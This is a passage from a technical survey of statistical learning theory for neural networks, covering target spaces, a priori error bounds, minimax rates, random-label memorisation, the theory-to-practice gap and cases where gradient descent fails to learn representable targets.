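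Nobody knows whether a fourth layer enlarges the native space again, or whether deeper spaces eventually contain every function of bounded slope. Three layers can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of up to eleven inputs, and no continuous piecewise linear function is known to need more. Extra layers may still reduce the number of neurons or the size of the weights, but a function's membership in the native space does not show whether they do.

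### Comparing the three spaces

Measured against three of the demands on a target space for two-layer networks, the deep spaces have different gaps:

| | Compositional classes | Flow-induced spaces | Native spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the target | chain of smooth functions of few inputs | limit of residual networks with bounded weights | limit of networks with bounded weight-decay cost |
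| Direct theorem with a rate | yes | yes, for extremely deep networks | not given |
| Inverse theorem | not given | yes | yes, by construction |
| Complexity bound | yes, for networks of suitable size | yes, for a modified space | not given |

The native space is the most closely linked to training. Ongie and Parhi prove that, with N examples, some network with at most N² neurons per hidden layer minimises the sum of the fitting error and the weight-decay penalty over the whole native space. For a thousand examples, that limit is a million neurons per layer. The compositional classes have more useful error bounds, so it would help to know how they relate to the native space.

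Ongie and Parhi leave this question open, but we can answer it at the extremes. The square root has smoothness 1/2, so it can be a node in a compositional target, but its slope is unbounded, so no native space contains it. At the other extreme, every infinitely differentiable function on a bounded region is a Barron function. If every node is infinitely differentiable, we can stack their networks into a deeper one and keep the cost bounded, so the target belongs to a native space of sufficient depth. We don't know how much smoothness between these extremes is enough for membership, or in general how fast the cost grows with the number of nodes and levels.

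### Are efficiently computable functions compositional?

A compositional class would be easier to justify if it contained nearly every target of interest. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, argues that every efficiently computable function is "compositionally sparse". The argument runs as follows:

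1. Round the inputs to n bits and the outputs to m bits. Suppose that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute the rounded function in a number of steps that grows only polynomially in n + m.
2. Lay out the computation step by step. What a memory cell contains after one step depends only on a few neighbouring cells and the machine's internal state. The whole computation therefore becomes a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with at most three inputs.
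3. Treat each gate as a node. The result is a dependency graph like the eight-input tree, though usually much larger.
4. Replace each gate by a small network. For example, σ(x + y − 1) computes "x and y" for two bits. This gives a deep network of polynomial size that is accurate to within 2^(−m) at every rounded input.

The error can be larger between the rounded inputs, by up to the target's greatest slope times 2^(−n), so we again need a limit on the slope.

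This convincingly shows that the networks exist, but it does not place the target in one of Schmidt-Hieber's classes with useful constants. Those classes limit the number and smoothness of the links, whereas Poggio's graph grows with the required precision and its nodes are logic gates that jump between 0 and 1. We can see why these limits matter if we fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, stretch it back to its full length, and do this thirty times. A short program can do it, and each step is a function of one variable with a slope of at most 2, but the result is a zigzag with 2²⁹ (about 540 million) teeth. A thousand examples would not help us predict its value elsewhere unless we already had a short list of candidates that included it.

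The class also excludes nothing until we limit the number of gates. "Polynomial" describes how circuits grow with the number of bits, and every function of exactly twenty bits has some circuit. Suppose we allow 1,000 gates. Each gate follows one of 256 possible rules and takes its three inputs from at most 1,020 wires, so these circuits compute fewer than 2^38,000 of the 2^1,048,576 functions on twenty bits. By the formula for a list of candidates, about 211,000 examples would guarantee an error of at most 1/8 with 95% confidence. Without an assumption, every learner fails on some target if it has fewer than 524,288 examples, which is more than twice as many.

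A limit on the number of gates is a real restriction, like the assumption that a short program describes the target. The limit does not follow from the argument from computability, just as membership in the Barron space does not determine the value of the norm.

### Finding the structure

The figure of 211,000 examples assumes that the learner can find a circuit that fits them. Trees show that this search can take too much computation even when the number of examples needed is modest. There are 315 ways to arrange eight inputs in a tree like the one above, and about 10⁷⁰ ways to arrange 64. If we try every arrangement, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of arrangements, and that logarithm is about 161 for 64 inputs. But no computer could try 10⁷⁰ arrangements one by one.

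Sometimes the choice of arrangement does not matter. For example, all 315 trees represent Poggio's product of eight inputs. At the other extreme, encryption functions are efficiently computable, but their designers intend examples not to reveal the key.

Poggio also describes an easy case, in which the training data include the output of every gate. The learner can then learn each gate separately, and the number of examples and the training time grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit. For the tree, the data would have to include the values of h1 to h6 as well as the final output. Ordinary regression data contain only the inputs and the final output, so this result does not apply to them.

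Part of the structure may instead come from earlier training. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) use compositional classes to study models already trained on a large data set. They assume that inserting a new piece, called an adapter, into the middle of such a model can bring it close to the new target. If the existing model supplies h1 to h4 and h7, for example, the learner only has to find h5 and h6. The rate of learning then depends on these middle nodes and on the smoothness of h7, but not on h1 to h4.

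In an experiment with clip-art images, an image-recognition network with 68 million weights did best with a single-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million weights needed a deeper one. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because the adapter's depth does not show whether the larger network had learned the right nodes. Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to train a model to have the property they assume.

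## Turning the assumption into an error bound

If we know a limit Q on the target's Barron norm, we can calculate how many examples a two-layer network needs, much as the engineer could from a limit on the slope. E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call the result an a priori estimate, a term they borrow from the numerical solution of differential equations. An a priori bound contains the norm of the target, so we can state it before training. An a posteriori bound contains the norm of the trained network, which nobody knows until training ends. Norm-based a posteriori bounds were of little use at the time. According to E and colleagues, the best ones for some real two-layer networks were of order 100,000. (Compression bounds, which are also a posteriori, have since become informative.)

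A priori bounds for neural networks usually follow the same recipe:

1. Assume that the target lies in a ball of the target space, meaning that its norm is at most some number Q.
2. Exhibit a network in the hypothesis class that comes close to any such target. Its error is an upper limit on the approximation error.
3. Bound the estimation error by the complexity of the class.
4. Add the two bounds.
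5. Choose the size of the network, or the strength of a penalty on its weights, to make the sum as small as possible.
6. Compare the result with a minimax lower bound, a level of error that no learning method can beat for every target in the ball.

The network in step 2 is needed only for the proof, and training does not have to find it. The recipe assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, so it leaves out the optimization error.

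### A penalty in place of a size limit

E and colleagues apply the recipe to two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons. Each of the d inputs lies between −1 and 1, the target takes values between 0 and 1, and the network's output is cut off to the same range. The loss is half the squared error. Training minimises

J(f) = Rₙ(f) + λ(P(f) + 1)

where P(f) is the path norm of the network f and λ is at least 4√(2 ln(2d)/n). Let f̂ be the network that minimises J. Let g be the network from the direct theorem, which has a squared error of at most 3Q²/m and a path norm of at most 2Q. Without noise, and for Q of at least 1, the proof runs as follows:

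1. With high probability, the risk and the empirical risk of every network f differ by at most 4√(2 ln(2d)/n) × (P(f) + 1), plus a smaller term. To show this, E and colleagues apply the complexity bound to path norms up to 1, up to 2 and so on, and divide the permitted failure probability among these classes, as in structural risk minimisation.
2. Since λ is at least as large as the coefficient in step 1, the penalty covers the gap. R(f̂) is therefore at most J(f̂) plus a smaller term.
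3. Since f̂ minimises J, J(f̂) is at most J(g).
4. Since the path norm of g is at most 2Q, J(g) is at most R(g) + 8λQ plus a smaller term.

With the smallest permitted λ, the squared error of the trained network is then of order

Q²/m + Q√(ln(d)/n)

apart from factors logarithmic in n. Noise adds further logarithmic factors, provided that its large values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution.

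The number of neurons m appears only in the first term, so a wider network never makes this bound worse. For Q = 10, the complexity bound 2Q√(2 ln(2d)/n) falls to 0.01 at about 42 million examples when there are d = 100 inputs, and at about 61 million when d = 1,000.

The proof's constants increase these numbers. With the smallest permitted λ, the term 8λQ is sixteen times the complexity bound, so reducing that term to 0.01 takes 256 times as many examples, or about 11 billion with 100 inputs.

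The formula for λ contains d and n but not Q, so we can train the network without knowing the target's norm. We need Q only to predict the error.

### Balancing by the number of neurons

In 1994, Barron had to limit the number of neurons, m, to balance approximation error against estimation error. His bound, C²/m + (md/n) log n, is smallest when m is about C√(n/(d log n)), and the error is then of order C√((d/n) log n). If C = 10, d = 100 inputs, n = 42 million examples and the unstated constants are 1, the bound is smallest at about 1,550 neurons, where it is 0.13. The estimation term alone is more than 1.2 with 30,000 neurons and more than 41 with a million.

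Barron's best network has about 158,000 weights, far fewer than the number of examples. He also proved that a complexity penalty can choose m from the data with a similar error bound, so the user does not have to know C. But his bound is not useful for a network with more weights than examples, because its estimation term depends on the number of weights. The estimation term in E and colleagues' bound depends instead on the size of the weights.

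Limiting the size of the weights instead of their number need not worsen the convergence rate. In *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Yang and Zhou (2023) prove that sufficiently wide two-layer networks with a norm constraint on their weights reach the best possible rates, up to logarithmic factors, for functions with smoothness below (d + 3)/2 and for a space closely related to the Barron space.

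### The best possible rate

An upper bound on the error may be weak because the method is poor, the proof is loose, or the target space is too large for any method to do well. A minimax lower bound helps to tell these cases apart. Each method has a worst-case expected error over the targets in the ball. The minimax error is the lowest of these values across all methods, and the minimax rate is how fast it falls as n grows.

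For targets with s bounded derivatives, a network with W weights can reach a squared error of about W^(−2s/d), and its estimation error is about W/n. The two are equal when W = n^(d/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Charles Stone showed in 1982 that this is the minimax rate.

Comparing an error bound with the minimax rate can show that its proof is wasteful. Tang examines an earlier theorem on fully connected networks whose rate was only n^(−s/(s+d)). The earlier proof converted a sparse approximating network into a fully connected one, which made the network much larger than necessary and upset the balance between approximation and estimation error. Tang constructs a narrower network with the same accuracy and obtains the minimax rate up to logarithms. With s = 1 and 100 inputs, this doubles the exponent from about 0.010 to 0.020. Neither exponent is of practical use,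 and the lower bound implies that no better proof or method can raise it further without a stronger assumption about the target.

Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, study an assumption of this kind. Their condition is a version of Barron's Fourier condition with an adjustable smoothness s,

∫ (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂(ω)| dω ≤ 1

where f̂(ω) is again the strength of the wave with frequency ω. With s = 1 this is close to the condition of 1993. They prove that a deep ReLU network with S nonzero weights can come within about S^(−1/2−s/d) of any such target at every input. The network adds up waves and computes each cosine with a subnetwork 21 neurons wide. Its squared error is therefore about S^(−1−2s/d), and the estimation error is about S/n. These are equal when S = n^(d/(2d+2s)), which gives a squared error of

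n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s))

Ma and Yang also prove that no method has a faster rate, apart from logarithms. We can see where the rate comes from by counting functions that are hard to tell apart:

1. There are about R^d mutually orthogonal waves with whole-number frequencies of size about R. A wave that satisfies the condition has a height of about R^(−s).
2. Switch each wave on or off and average over all R^d positions. Even after discarding functions that are too similar, the number that remain is exponential in R^d. Their squared distances from each other are about R^(−(d+2s)).
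3. One noisy example carries an amount of information about which function is the target that is roughly proportional to this squared distance, so n examples carry about nR^(−(d+2s)).
4. Identifying the target takes about R^d bits. If n is too small to supply them, every method has a squared error of about R^(−(d+2s)) on some target.
5. The two amounts are equal when R = n^(1/(2d+2s)), which gives the same rate as the upper bound.

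For compositional targets, Tang's upper bound has the same form as the rate for smooth functions, but with the number of inputs to each piece in place of d. No method can do better, because the class includes ordinary smooth functions of that many inputs. With 100 inputs, the three assumptions compare as follows:

| Assumption about the target | Exponent of squared error | Value for d = 100 | Growth in sample for a tenfold cut in error |
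|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, s = 1 | 2s/(2s + d) | 0.020 | about 10⁵¹ times |
| Spectral Barron, s = 1 | (d + 2s)/(2d + 2s) | 0.505 | 96 times |
| Compositional, two-input pieces of smoothness β = 2 | 2β/(2β + 2) | 0.667 | 32 times |

The difference between the first row and the others is large enough to determine whether learning is feasible. Much less can be concluded from the difference between the last two rows, because the table omits logarithms and constants, including one that depends on the size of a compositional target's graph.

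The logarithms can matter just as much. Ma and Yang's upper bound includes log n raised to a power, which is about 3.5 for s = 1 and 100 inputs. With a million examples, the rate alone gives 0.0009, but the logarithmic factor is about 10,000, so the product is close to 10. A target that satisfies their condition stays between −1 and 1, so always answering 0 has a squared error of at most 1. Even with bounded noise and all constants set to 1, the theorem improves on that guarantee only beyond about two billion examples.

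For s = 1 the improvement over Barron's exponent of 1/2 is also slight, reducing the last column from 100 to 96. The lower bound is more valuable because it shows that no method will do much better under this assumption.

### Networks that can fit random labels

Ma and Yang's optimal network has about √n weights when d is large, or roughly a thousand for a million examples. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (2023) points out that earlier proofs of optimal rates for deep networks also used networks with fewer weights than examples. Networks used in practice often have far more weights than examples, so one objection is that this kind of theory explains the wrong networks.

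The best-known form of this objection comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, with random ones. A small version of the Inception image-recognition network, with 1.65 million weights, fitted all the random labels. It classified 9.8% of test images correctly, about what guessing would achieve. When they trained the same network on the true labels, without weight decay or random cropping, it again fitted every training label but classified 85.8% of test images correctly. Using both regularizers raised this to 89.1%.

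"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each projected point a neuron that becomes active just before it. The outer weights can then be set one at a time from left to right, because each neuron changes the output only at its own point and those after it. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 3,072 colour values each, 103,072 weights are enough.

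The experiment rules out explanations based on any bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on the hypothesis class, the inputs and the number of examples. Such a bound has the same value for true and random labels. The gap for random labels was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. It gives almost no information about the network trained on the true labels, whose gap was 14 points. Bounds based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the whole class have this defect, as do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much the trained network can change when one example is replaced, whatever the labels are.

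E and colleagues' bound avoids the defect because it includes the norm of the target. By the complexity bound, networks need a path norm of at least about √n/(2√(2 ln(2d))) to match nearly all patterns of n signs exactly. This minimum grows without limit with n, whereas a target in the Barron space always has a good approximation with path norm at most 2Q.

*A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) measures the difficulty of a classification problem by the smallest norm of a function that is at least 1 on the positive inputs and at most −1 on the negative ones. This norm can vary greatly between labellings of the same inputs. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. If the label is positive exactly when the first coordinate is 1, the function 2σ(x₁) − 1 suffices, and its norm is at most 3. But a complexity argument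 in the paper shows that some labellings of the same 3¹⁰⁰ points require a norm of at least about 10²³. Penalising the norm during training can therefore favour the easy labellings, even when the network is wide enough to fit all of them.

The penalty had a large effect in experiments by E and colleagues. They trained networks with 10,000 neurons on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Path norm |
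|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 100% | 84.5% | about 5,800 |
| With penalty | 87.4% | 86.9% | about 14 |

The penalised network had a path norm about 400 times smaller and did slightly better on new images. This supports the claim that good solutions with small norms exist. The bound is still uninformative, because with the theorem's constants a path norm of 14 allows a gap of about 2.5 between risk and empirical risk, while the loss here cannot exceed 0.5. The experiment also used a λ ten times smaller than the theorem requires.

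### Soft preferences

The path-norm penalty falls more heavily on some networks than on others but excludes none. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias and argues that it should replace hard limits on the hypothesis class. His general bound has the same form as the one for short programs, with ln(1/P(f)) in place of the program-length term. Here P(f) is a weight assigned before training to each function f in a countable class, and the weights add up to at most 1. The size of the class does not appear in the bound, so adding functions of low weight does not weaken the guarantee for the others. A function that memorises random labels will usually have so little weight that its bound is useless, while one that fits real labels may have enough weight for a good bound. The bound can therefore differ between true and random labels,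 as it must in light of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Wilson cites a 2022 result of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

He also argues that fitting noise is not unique to neural networks. A high-degree polynomial with a stronger penalty on its higher-degree terms, like the one Goldblum and colleagues used, can fit pure noise. Gaussian processes, which are closely related to kernel methods, reproduce the pattern on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

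A soft preference can reduce the approximation error without greatly increasing the estimation error. Wilson describes networks that prefer a symmetry, such as giving the same answer when a molecule is rotated, but can depart from it. These networks often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in when the data had the symmetry exactly, and much better when the data had it only approximately or not at all.

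A promise made before training still requires the assumption that some function with substantial weight comes close to the target.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a further difficulty for networks that fit noisy data perfectly. If even the best classifier is wrong with probability q, every classifier has risk at least q. A network with zero training error therefore has a gap of at least q between its training error and its risk, however much data it was trained on. A bound on this gap cannot shrink to zero, although the network itself may be close to the best possible. E and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty only because their penalty can stop the network from fitting the noise.

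The random-label experiment thus rules out justifying a network by the size of its class, but it does not rule out the recipe. For two-layer networks, the recipe can use a norm instead of size. However, the resulting theorem applies to networks trained with a suitable penalty, and Zhang and colleagues found networks that generalised well without one.

### What the bounds assume about training

E and colleagues call this the most unsatisfactory aspect of their result, since practitioners rely on implicit regularization, a tendency of training to find good solutions without an explicit penalty. Even for the penalised network, the theorem concerns the exact minimiser of J and gives no method for finding it. Ma and Yang likewise analyse an exact least-squares fit. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) uses a path-norm penalty and assumes "for simplicity" that its minimisation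 problem has a solution.

The proof does not need an exact minimum. Step 3 of E and colleagues' argument uses only the inequality J(f̂) ≤ J(g), where g is the network constructed for the proof. If training stops at a network whose penalised loss exceeds J(g) by 0.01, the bound on the risk rises by about 0.01. But the penalised loss can have many local minima, and the recipe does not guarantee that training will bring it down to near J(g).

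Without a penalty in training, we need another reason to expect a small norm. Zhang and colleagues give one for linear models. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using one or a few examples at a time, converges in these models to a fit of small norm. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, takes as a working hypothesis that training algorithms for deep networks also favour some perfect fits over others. Wilson doubts that the algorithm matters so much. He cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until they found networks with low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He thinks much of the preference may come from the architecture, because good solutions occupy more of the space of weights than bad ones.

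Neither explanation shows that ordinary training achieves the rate for the Barron space. In the settings that theorists had managed to analyse by 2018, E and colleagues report, gradient descent made a network perform no better than a kernel method with its inner weights fixed at their random starting values. Such a kernel method can do badly on a single ReLU neuron, which lies outside its RKHS if the inner weights are spread evenly over all directions. E and colleagues measured how fast the error falls on this target, and fitted it by n^(−β):

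| Number of inputs | β for two-layer networks | β for the kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 |

With 1,000 inputs, cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many examples for the network and about 14 million times as many for the kernel method. The target has the same small Barron norm for both methods, so the assumption about the target gives the better rate only if training adapts the inner weights to the target.

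## When the class contains the target and learning still fails

If the hypothesis class contains the target, the approximation error is zero, but the estimation and optimization errors can still be large. Even when a small neural network computes the target exactly, there may be too few examples to identify the target, or gradient descent may fail to find it. A network may also have few weights only because those weights have a very large number of digits.

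### A fast rate in weights and a slow rate in examples

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, define target spaces by how quickly networks approximate their members. Their definition fixes a rate α and limits on the number of layers and the size of the weights. A function on the d-dimensional unit cube belongs to the unit ball of the approximation space if its values lie between −1 and 1 and, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of it at every input. Assuming a large α is a strong form of the standard assumption, because even small networks then come very close to the target.

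A polynomial of degree k in d variables has about k^d coefficients, and for smooth targets about k^d well-chosen examples are enough to achieve the same rate as the best polynomial of that degree. If the same were true of networks, about n examples would be enough to find a network with n weights, and the error would fall at the rate α in the number of examples as well as in the number of weights.

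For networks the hope fails. Let L be the largest number of layers, counting the output layer, with L at least 3 and no weight larger than 1. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that, with N noise-free examples, the best guarantee on the largest error over the cube falls as N^(−β), where

β = (1/d) × α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋)

and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. However large α is, β stays below 1/d. If the depth has no limit, β is zero. Adcock and Dexter had found in experiments that trained networks did not reach the rates promised by approximation theory, and had called this the theory-to-practice gap.

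The gap is much smaller for the average error. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, prove that the exponent for the root-mean-square error is at most 1/2 + β. With d = 10, α = 2 and L = 3, a tenfold cut in error has these costs, apart from lower-order factors:

| Resource | Growth for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|
| Weights | 3.2 times |
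| Examples, for the root-mean-square error | between 58 and 1,000 times |
| Examples, for the largest error | 10¹⁵ times |

With noisy outputs, the root-mean-square error in estimating even a single unknown constant falls only as N^(−1/2). In high dimensions, the limit on the average error is therefore hardly stricter than the limit noise already imposes. The gap matters most in applications that need a guarantee at every input, such as security-critical systems or the numerical solution of differential equations.

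### Bumps that the examples miss

Grohs and colleagues give a short proof of these limits:

1. Take any N inputs and put a cube of half-width r around each. Together these cubes cover at most N(2r)^d of the volume. For r = N^(−1/d)/4 this is 2^(−d), so at least half of all possible centres y lie outside every cube.
2. A small ReLU network can compute a bump around such a y that is zero at all N inputs. A narrower bump needs steeper slopes, so with limited weights it has to be lower to stay in the unit ball. Its height is of order N^(−β).
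3. The bump, its negative and the zero function all give the output 0 at the N inputs, so the learner returns the same answer for all three. On either the bump or its negative, this answer is wrong by at least the height of the bump.
4. The root-mean-square error is smaller by a factor of about the square root of the bump's volume. That volume is of order 1/N, which adds 1/2 to the exponent.

Yarotsky used a grid of bumps to show that networks need many weights to approximate smooth functions. The argument here uses only one bump, which needs few weights.

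With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, r is about 0.125 and more than 99.9% of possible centres are far enough from every example. But the bump occupies less than a millionth of the cube, so 10,000 fresh random test cases would almost certainly all miss it too.

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) point out in *Sobolev-type embeddings for neural network approximation spaces* that, when error is measured by its largest value, a simple method that uses no networks achieves the best possible rate. It records the target's values on a regular grid and returns a constant in each cell.

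Grohs and colleagues extend the limits to operator learning, in which each input is itself a function, such as the initial temperature profile used to predict a rod's temperature. Their results cover two common architectures, deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators. Because the inputs vary in infinitely many directions, the term β disappears. The exponent is then at most 1/2 for the root-mean-square error and zero for the largest error over a suitable compact set of input functions. The root-mean-square limit assumes that the input distribution spreads over arbitrarily many independent directions. If a few numbers determine every input function, the limits for finite d apply instead.

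### Recovering a network to a uniform tolerance

These rates leave out constants, which could make them irrelevant at realistic sample sizes. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, give an explicit bound for the realizable case, in which the target is a network and the learner knows its architecture. Suppose the network has d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and no weight larger than c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every input, any learner needs at least

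2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

examples, even if it chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, the network has about 11,000 weights and the bound is about 10¹⁶⁰ examples.

The number is so large partly because networks in this class can have outputs of about 10¹³, which makes the tolerance roughly one part in 10¹⁶. Under a stricter limit on the weights, where the squared weights in each layer sum to at most c², the general formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ examples for the same tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 it gives less than one example, so it sets no meaningful requirement. Berner and colleagues note that with strong regularization the exponential growth appears only at very small tolerances. For the root-mean-square error, a number of examples polynomial in d is enough.

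They also tested whether ordinary training shows the same pattern. The targets, called teachers, were 40 networks with random weights and one or three inputs. They trained other networks on 100 to 100,000 examples from each teacher, using three widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds, for 8,640 runs in all. For each sample size they reported the error of the best training setup on its hardest teacher. The largest error was clearly above the average error, and with one input it almost stopped falling as the sample grew. In one case with 100 examples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error 0.00039, because the teacher had spikes between the examples. This supports the explanation by bumps, but experiments with at most three inputs cannot test how the difficulty grows with d.

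The sampling obstacle is a worst-case result. For every learner, some target in the class is hard to learn, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are also hard. Knowing more about the target can remove the obstacle. For example, if a low-degree polynomial is known to approximate the target well, the learner can fit the polynomial first and then convert it into a network.

Assuming that the target is compositional does not remove this problem. If h is a low, smooth bump near zero, then h(|x − y|²) is a composition of smooth functions that each take few inputs, but it vanishes outside a small ball around y. If h has s bounded derivatives, the argument above limits the exponent for the largest error to 2s/d, which still shrinks as d grows.

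### Targets that gradient descent does not find

In other cases a modest number of examples is enough to identify the target, but training does not find it. In 2016 Matus Telgarsky demonstrated the power of depth using the triangle function, a zigzag made by repeatedly folding the interval from 0 to 1. A network can compute it with one narrow layer per fold. As a classification problem, it divides the interval into 2ⁿ equal stripes labelled alternately +1 and −1. If we know that n is between 1 and 30, there are 30 candidates, and by the formula for a list, 52 examples are enough for an error of at most 1/8 with 95% confidence.

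*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent fails on these stripes as n grows, even when it trains a network deep enough to represent them. The paper's criterion is weak approximation, defined using the hinge loss, max(1 − y f(x), 0), for which a function that always answers 0 has a risk of 1. A class weakly approximates a sequence of targets if its best member has a risk of at most 1 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, a bound that may be only slightly better than always answering 0.

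By their theorem, if three-layer networks (those with two hidden layers) cannot weakly approximate the targets, then gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress in any polynomial number of steps. The proof has three parts:

1. Near the starting point, a small change in any one weight changes the network's output by a function of the input with a limited slope.
2. Three-layer networks can approximate every function with a limited slope. If the target were noticeably correlated with one of these functions, a three-layer network could weakly approximate the target.
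3. The correlations are therefore tiny, and so is the useful part of the gradient. The weights hardly move, so they stay in the region where part 1 applies.

Counting sign changes shows why simple functions fail on the stripes. Between two sign changes, a function gives every stripe the same label, so its right and wrong answers on neighbouring stripes cancel, except on at most one stripe. With n = 30 there are about a billion stripes, so even a function with a million sign changes along the interval classifies at most 50.05% of inputs correctly.

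The theorem requires the exact gradient of the risk, as if the sample were infinite. The inputs are uniform on a cube whose dimension stays fixed while n grows, and the three-layer networks used for comparison may have a width exponential in that dimension. The starting weights must lie in a region where the output and its gradient change at a limited rate. Xavier initialization, a standard random choice of starting weights, satisfies this condition with high probability if the activation function is differentiable, but the proof does not cover training with the ReLU.

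Parities are a second example. Each input is a list of n signs, +1 or −1, and a parity multiplies the signs in some fixed subset of positions. The product depends only on the sum of the chosen signs, which takes at most n + 1 values, so a two-layer ReLU network with about n neurons can compute it. For n = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, and the list formula gives 579 training examples. Without noise, each training example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so a computer can solve for the subset quickly.

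But many learners use only averages over the data. A statistical-query algorithm asks for the average of some function of the input and label, and gets an answer that is correct to within a set tolerance. Different parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so any query's squared correlations with them sum to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query can therefore single out at most 10,000 parities, and in the worst case it takes about 10²⁶ queries to find the right one. Malach and colleagues prove that, in general, an efficient statistical-query algorithm can do slightly better than chance on a class if and only if a kernel method with polynomially many features can weakly approximate the class.

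Neither result rules out learning by stochastic gradient descent, the method used in practice. Malach and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Abbe and Sandon that a network trained on one example at a time can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm. A similar theorem for stochastic gradient descent would therefore have to rest on unproved assumptions about computation, such as those behind cryptography.

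The result for parities is a worst case over a class, whereas the one for stripes concerns one specific function for each n. In both cases, assuming that something simple is correlated with the target removes the training obstacle. Such a target can still benefit from a stronger architecture. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, study the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. For certain distributions of d inputs, two-layer networks need a width exponential in d to bring the mean squared error below order 1/d⁴. With one more nonlinearity at the output, gradient descent reaches any accuracy with polynomially many examples, neurons and steps, while the hidden layer stays fixed at its random starting weights. Malach and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover such targets, because two-layer networks seem able to approximate them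 weakly.

### Fast rates that need many digits

Yarotsky's counting argument did not rule out that very deep networks could approximate functions with s bounded derivatives to within ε using about ε^(−d/(2s)) weights, the square root of the number that polynomials need. Later constructions achieved this with networks of constant width and growing depth, whose error with N weights is of order N^(−2s/d), compared with N^(−s/d) for polynomials. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes this improvement to bit encoding, which packs many binary digits into one weight and uses the layers to read them out.

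Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, count bits instead of weights. B bits can distinguish at most 2^B functions, so for functions with s derivatives, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve is of order B^(−s/d). In the deep construction, rounding errors can multiply from layer to layer, so Mao and Xu allow about N² bits for each of the N weights, or N³ in total. This gives an error of order B^(−2s/(3d)), which is worse than polynomials achieve with the same number of bits, because their coefficients need only about log N bits each.

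For s = 2 and d = 4, halving the error takes four times as many coefficients with polynomials but only twice as many weights with the deep network. The number of bits grows by a factor of slightly more than four with polynomials and by a factor of eight with the deep network. Mao and Xu note that a more careful construction might need fewer bits, so the network's factor may be less than eight, but it cannot be less than four.

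An extreme example has only three parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋))

With the right parameters, this function can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like. The rounding divides the interval into numbered steps, and a single, large enough θ₂ sends every step to roughly the right value. For 100 steps with a precision of one part in ten, θ₂ must be on the order of 10¹⁰⁰, so writing it down takes about as many digits as listing the 100 values.

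The faster rate does not improve learning either. When the width is constant, the VC dimension of these deep networks grows roughly as N², so their estimation error is about N²/n for n examples. Balancing this against the squared approximation error N^(−4s/d) gives n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which is the minimax rate that slower approximations already reach.

The entropy limit is also a worst case, because a particular smooth function may have a short description. A narrower target space can improve the rate for the whole class. For functions with a limited Barron norm, the error of the best B-bit list falls as B^(−1/2−3/(2d)), and two-layer networks come within logarithmic factors of this. Mao and Xu conclude that rates independent of dimension come from the smaller target space and not from any special power of networks. An approximation theorem should also limit the size of the weights and the effect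 of rounding them, so that the precision it requires is explicit. Some language models still predict well after Lotfi and colleagues rounded their weights to about two bits, so those models do not depend on high precision in single weights.

### A random fit can still generalise

Bad fits always exist in a large network, but they may be rare. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that has no preference for simple functions. It takes a ReLU network of width W and depth D and draws its weights uniformly at random from all settings, within a fixed range, that fit the n examples to within a tolerance τ. Suppose that a smaller network of width w and depth k comes within τ/2 of the target at every input. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random fit is wrong by more than τ is at most of order

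wkWD/n

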